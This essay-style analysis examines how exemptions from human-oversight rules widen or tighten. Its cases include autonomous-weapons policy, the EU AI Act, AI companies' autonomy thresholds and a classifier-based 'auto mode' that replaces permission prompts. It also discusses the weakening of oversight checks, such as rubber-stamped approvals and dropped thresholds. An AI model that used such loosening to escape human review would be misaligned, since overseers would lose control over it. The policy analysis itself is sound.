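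The law can also change what people think is right. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress debated letting the government track people's internet use without a warrant. One side compared this to recording the phone numbers a person dials, which the Supreme Court had approved 22 years earlier, and the other side rejected the comparison. According to Volokh, few people asked whether the earlier ruling had been right. He thinks busy people often treat a law's existence as evidence that it is sensible, especially on technical subjects where they have no firm views. He calls this plausible but unproven.

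An exemption may be widening when people arguing for more machine discretion treat it as settled. The United States did this at the UN when it cited the record of Phalanx, a ship-defense gun, but there is little evidence that this changed anyone's mind, since most parties to the talks still wanted to negotiate a treaty. Surveys from before and after an exemption would be better evidence of its effect than speeches by governments that already supported it.

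Small changes may escape notice. Most people don't care about a ban on one rare type of rifle, and Volokh observes that reporters lose interest by the sixth or seventh step in a series. Modest changes should then add up to something people would have rejected at the start. This seems to have happened with police Tasers in England and Wales, which spread in five steps from firearms officers in 2003 to part-time volunteers in 2022. A minister would probably not have proposed giving them to volunteers in 2003. In a smaller example from the EU AI Act, the European Commission failed to abolish registration for self-exempted systems, but the deletion of providers' reasons from the public register went through. Apathy about small changes would explain this, but so would ordinary bargaining.

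Problems with enforcement can create demand for a new rule, even when no voter's preferences change. Volokh imagines a society where marijuana is legal and any change needs 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get 50% and fail. A mild ban gets 60% and passes, but people ignore it. 20% of voters would have preferred to keep marijuana legal, but they think an ignored law is worse than a strict one. With their votes, the strict ban now gets 60% and passes. Going back to legalisation would get only 50%, so the strict ban stays.

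Permission prompts show the same pattern. Careful human review may be the best option, but a prompt that users approve without reading takes time and gives little protection. Anthropic argued for auto mode on these grounds. In other cases, enforcement problems have led to tighter exemptions. The SCHUFA ruling, for example, closed a gap that companies could have used to avoid the rule.

The last main cause is that an exemption creates a group with an interest in extending it. If marijuana sales became legal but advertising did not, the new industry would have money and employees to lobby for advertising. Sometimes a law affects later votes just by changing the size of a group. In another of Volokh's examples, half of voters own guns. A handgun ban is opposed by 80% of them and 25% of other voters, so it fails with 52.5% against. If costly training rules gradually reduce gun owners to 40% of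 voters, opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass.

There is no clear case of companies lobbying to widen an exemption for autonomous systems that they rely on. More than 110 businesses lobbied to pause the AI Act, but they wanted to postpone duties, and they didn't owe their existence to an exemption. A better test will come after December 2027, when companies start to rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. It would be good evidence if those companies then lobbied for a fifth condition and similar companies that don't use the exemption didn't.

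### Vague terms and unplanned combinations

Schauer thought that a slippery slope requires either imprecise language or people who don't fully grasp the distinction being drawn. Volokh partly disagrees, because a gun register makes confiscation easier even if everyone understands the difference between registering guns and confiscating them. Still, Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that slopes are more likely when the people deciding hold different theories, or share a theory that uses vague terms. "Preparatory task" in the AI Act and "appropriate" human judgment in the US weapons directive are both vague enough to raise this risk.

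They also describe "empirical vagueness", where a rule is precise on paper but nobody can measure what it refers to. For example, Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, but nobody can measure that pace precisely enough to tell when it has doubled.

Two decisions can also combine into a result that hardly anyone wanted. In Rizzo and Whitman's example, 51% of voters prefer generous welfare to the status quo. Once they have it, a different 51% would add limits on immigration. The two majorities overlap by only 2% of voters, and the other 98% would have preferred the original situation to the combination.

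Something similar may have happened to the AI Act. Delaying the high-risk duties was defensible, and so is exempting systems already on the market, since their makers can't easily redesign them. Together, the two rules let a company avoid the duties for years by releasing a product just before the duties start. It is unclear how many legislators wanted that result, but neither rule was written as an exemption for new products.

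### Experiments on shifting boundaries

In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) tested whether accepting one case makes people accept the next. They told 60 students about an imaginary Finnish scheme to protect land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Places with 224 and 259 species had qualified, while places with 114 and 149 had not. Thirty students then decided whether a place with 179 species should qualify. Of the 15 who had also read that a place with 194 species qualified, 11 said yes. None of the other 15, who had instead read that a place with 218 species qualified, said yes.

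The students seem to have followed the nearest precedent. The earlier decision closest to 179 was the yes at 194, which is 15 away, while the no at 149 is 30 away. When 218 replaced 194, the closest was the no at 149.

The remaining 30 students rated how convincing they found an argument that protecting the extra place would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. Their average rating was 4 when the extra place had 194 species, compared with 2.6 otherwise. People therefore seem to have some sense of when one decision is likely to lead to another.

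Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, had 40 students judge the same place twice, first after the distant example and then after the close one. Most said no the first time, but half said yes the second time. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, found more generally that people are more likely to put the two ends of a slope in one category when the ends are similar, and then find the argument stronger.

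A written number would probably have prevented most of this. If the Finnish law had required 200 species, 179 would have fallen short whatever else had qualified. That favours numerical thresholds over lists of examples like those in the Commission's draft guidelines. But Rizzo and Whitman point out that people can then argue about the number itself. If a state may not execute anyone with an IQ of 70 or less, someone will ask why a person with an IQ of 71 should be treated differently.

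A boundary can also move without any new precedent. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked which were blue. When the researchers cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 6%, people began to call purplish dots blue, even when they were warned about the effect and paid to resist it. In a similar experiment, people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject more of the innocent ones.

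This suggests that a severity line could tighten as machines get safer, because reviewers who rarely see a serious error start to object to minor ones. But when the researchers made blue dots more common, people counted fewer shades as blue, so a reviewer who sees risky actions all day might come to accept some of them as normal. Anthropic's testers showed no sign of stricter judgement. They saw mostly safe commands and still refused fewer dangerous ones as their sessions went on. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, since Levari's participants had to look at every dot, while many of the testers had probably stopped reading.

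Psychologists have also studied the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a small sign on the same subject. However, a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found only a small average effect, and nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

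### From the laboratory to rule-making

These experiments are most relevant to people who make many similar decisions themselves. A compliance officer who compares a new product with earlier exempt ones does much the same task as Corner's students. A programmer who approves one command and then a slightly riskier one resembles Freedman and Fraser's homeowners.

Legislation is further removed from these experiments. The homeowner who accepted the small sign was also asked to accept the large one, whereas the officials who revise a directive may not be those who wrote it ten years earlier. Officials also have lawyers, opponents and time to think, none of which the students had, but they face lobbying and deadlines, which could make slippage more likely. The experiments show that some of the causes are psychologically real, but not how often a law will widen.

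There is little other research on this question. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, note that psychologists have done only a few lines of empirical research on slippery-slope thinking, and most of it is about which arguments people believe, not whether the predictions come true. Volokh wanted to include case studies of legal change but decided they might be more controversial than persuasive, because it is hard to show that a second law would not have passed without the first.

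### Documented moves

| Rule | Year | Move | Direction | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tear gas in war | 1965 | Public learns of US use in Vietnam, which soon spreads to ordinary combat | Wider | Coverage |
| | 1970 | Britain decides that the Geneva Protocol does not cover CS | Wider | Coverage |
| | 1975 | US renounces first use, with exceptions | Tighter | Coverage |
| | 1997 | Treaty bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare | Tighter | Coverage |
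| Chemicals for police use | 2002 | Russia uses an opioid aerosol in a siege | Wider | Threshold |
| | 2021 | Treaty members rule out such aerosols | Tighter | Threshold |
| Police Tasers | 2004–2022 | More types of officer in England and Wales may carry them | Wider | Coverage |
| US weapons directive | 2023 | Exempts guns that defend uncrewed vehicles | Wider | Coverage |
| | 2023 | Requires a written record of each exemption | Tighter | Proof |
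| | 2023 | Requires a new review after substantial changes | Tighter | Coverage |
| EU AI Act | 2023 | Negotiators add the self-applied exemption | Wider | Coverage |
| | 2026 | Providers' reasons leave the public register | Wider | Visibility |
| | 2026 | High-risk duties start later | Wider | Coverage |
| | 2026 | Bans AI that makes fake intimate images or child abuse material | Tighter | Coverage |
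| Automated decisions | 2023 | EU court treats some credit scores as decisions | Tighter | Coverage |
| | 2026 | UK allows most significant decisions on ordinary legal grounds | Wider | Coverage |
| AI company frameworks | 2024–2025 | Three companies drop their autonomy thresholds | Wider | Coverage |
| | 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards without proof that a model needs them | Tighter | Proof |
| | 2026 | Anthropic raises its threshold for AI research | Wider | Threshold |
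| Auto mode | 2026 | Becomes the default | Wider | Coverage |
| | 2026 | Allows routine pushes to a project's main branch | Wider | Threshold |
| | 2026 | Sends the most destructive deletions back to the user | Tighter | Threshold |

Thirteen of these 22 moves widened an exemption and nine tightened one. The count is only a rough guide, since it gives a treaty the same weight as a change to one program's settings, and someone else could reasonably split or merge several rows. Still, tightening is common enough to show that exemptions don't always widen.

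Coverage changed far more often than anything else. Only one change reduced visibility, but such changes are harder to find. For instance, the Pentagon would not have to tell anyone if it granted more waivers of senior review.

### Selection bias

A list like this favours rules that changed, because journalists and lawyers write about amendments and rarely about a clause that has stayed the same for 15 years. Suppose that of 1,000 exemptions, 60 widen, 40 tighten and 900 stay the same. Someone who reads only about the changes will conclude that 60% of exemptions widen, when only 6% do.

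An opposite bias makes exemptions look less likely to widen than they are. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish a slippery-slope argument from the event it predicts, and note that a persuasive argument can prevent the event. If legislators refuse an exemption because they expect it to widen, it never appears among the exemptions that did, and the ones they refuse may well be those most likely to widen. A low rate of widening among existing exemptions could therefore mean that legislators heeded the warnings and refused the riskiest ones.

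A fairer test would follow every severity-tiered exemption in force on some past date, say 1 January 2010, to the present. Volokh also suggests studying cases where slippage seemed plausible but didn't happen. Germany's section 35a would be a good candidate, since authorities that want to save money have an obvious reason to automate discretionary decisions.

### Reliability as a rival explanation

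Exemptions may also widen because machines improve. The change is then what a reliability-based exemption calls for, not slippage.

If exemptions widen because systems have become more reliable, they should widen after good test results and only for the tasks that improved, and they should tighten again when errors rise. If an exemption widens without new evidence, or spreads to tasks nobody has tested, the cause is probably something else.

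Auto mode partly fits the reliability explanation. When Anthropic announced the new default for Claude Code, it published an experiment in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic then extended auto mode to people who use its other apps for office work, though the published results covered only Claude Code.

Reliability explains little of the widening in the other cases. The UK government changed its law mainly because it thought the old one was unclear and discouraged useful automation. Missing standards and guidance delayed the AI Act. Progress should have had the opposite effect on Anthropic's AI research threshold, because a more capable model is closer to the danger the threshold was meant to catch.

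Some rules start out too strict, so later changes to them are not always slippage. The 2021 draft of the AI Act, for example, covered some trivial software, and an exemption of some kind was probably an improvement.

### Provisions meant to hold the line

Public registers have had the clearest test. The Commission tried to end registration under the AI Act for systems that providers had themselves declared exempt, and the attempt failed. Opponents had time to object because the proposal was public and needed the agreement of two institutions. The written records that the US weapons directive requires are more vulnerable. The Pentagon could drop the requirement in its next revision without a vote, and since it doesn't publish the records, outsiders could not easily tell what had been lost.

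The AI Act also has a no-lowering clause, which forbids the Commission to reduce the Act's overall level of protection when it changes the conditions for exemption. The clause did not apply to the 2026 amendment, because Parliament and the Council made the changes themselves and it doesn't bind them. Such a clause can restrain an official with delegated powers but not the legislature, so it would be more useful against a series of small administrative changes than against a public campaign to simplify the law.

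Expiry dates force a decision without favouring either side. The Pentagon's ten-year rule for directives led to the 2023 revision, which widened some exemptions and tightened others. The effect of an expiry date depends mostly on which rule lapses if nobody acts. If an exemption expires, its supporters have to make their case again with whatever evidence has accumulated, whereas they only have to wait if the restriction expires. The Pentagon's rule applied to the whole directive, so letting it lapse would have removed the special review along with its exemptions.

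Requiring a review of modified systems is a sensible way to handle software updates, but there is no public evidence on how well it works. Under the US directive, the military services have an incentive to call each update minor. The AI Act gives companies a reason to put off useful improvements, because a significant design change brings an older system under the high-risk duties. A regulator could reduce both problems by also requiring reviews on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone reports a substantial change.

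Classification by outsiders has worked best where they could overrule the company, as the Court of Justice did with SCHUFA. METR, by contrast, could only publish its doubts about Anthropic's risk report. Once in place, outside checks may be good at keeping exemptions from widening, but the companies subject to them have good reason to oppose them. The European Parliament's plan to let a regulator object to exemptions under the AI Act was never adopted.

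Absolute bans have a mixed record. Britain narrowed the ban on poison gas by announcing that it didn't cover the tear gas CS. A later treaty banned the use of CS in war, but inspectors have since found it in a Ukrainian trench. Anthropic kept its ban on fully autonomous weapons despite pressure from the Pentagon, but other suppliers didn't have to follow it. A treaty or statute applies to more people, though governments can still reinterpret or ignore it.

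A slightly weaker rule may last longer. Rizzo and Whitman suggest using presumptions, which apply unless someone proves that a case is exceptional. People with a strong case can then get an exception without attacking the rule. But later decision-makers may treat the exceptions as precedents. In a model Rizzo and Whitman describe, judges care about their reputation for following earlier cases. Only the most compassionate judge makes the first exception, but each exception makes the next look less unusual, until most judges think there are too many. Waivers of the Pentagon's senior review could multiply in the same way. Publishing the number of waivers would help outsiders notice, and a rule that no waiver counts as a reason for another would address the cause more directly.

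Firm limits can also make minor exemptions easier to accept. Volokh argues that a secure constitutional right lets people support small restrictions they think are useful, because they worry less about where those restrictions will lead. A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people could likewise make an exemption for radar jammers easier to accept. Without such a ban, someone who doesn't object to jammers may still have a good reason to oppose exempting them.
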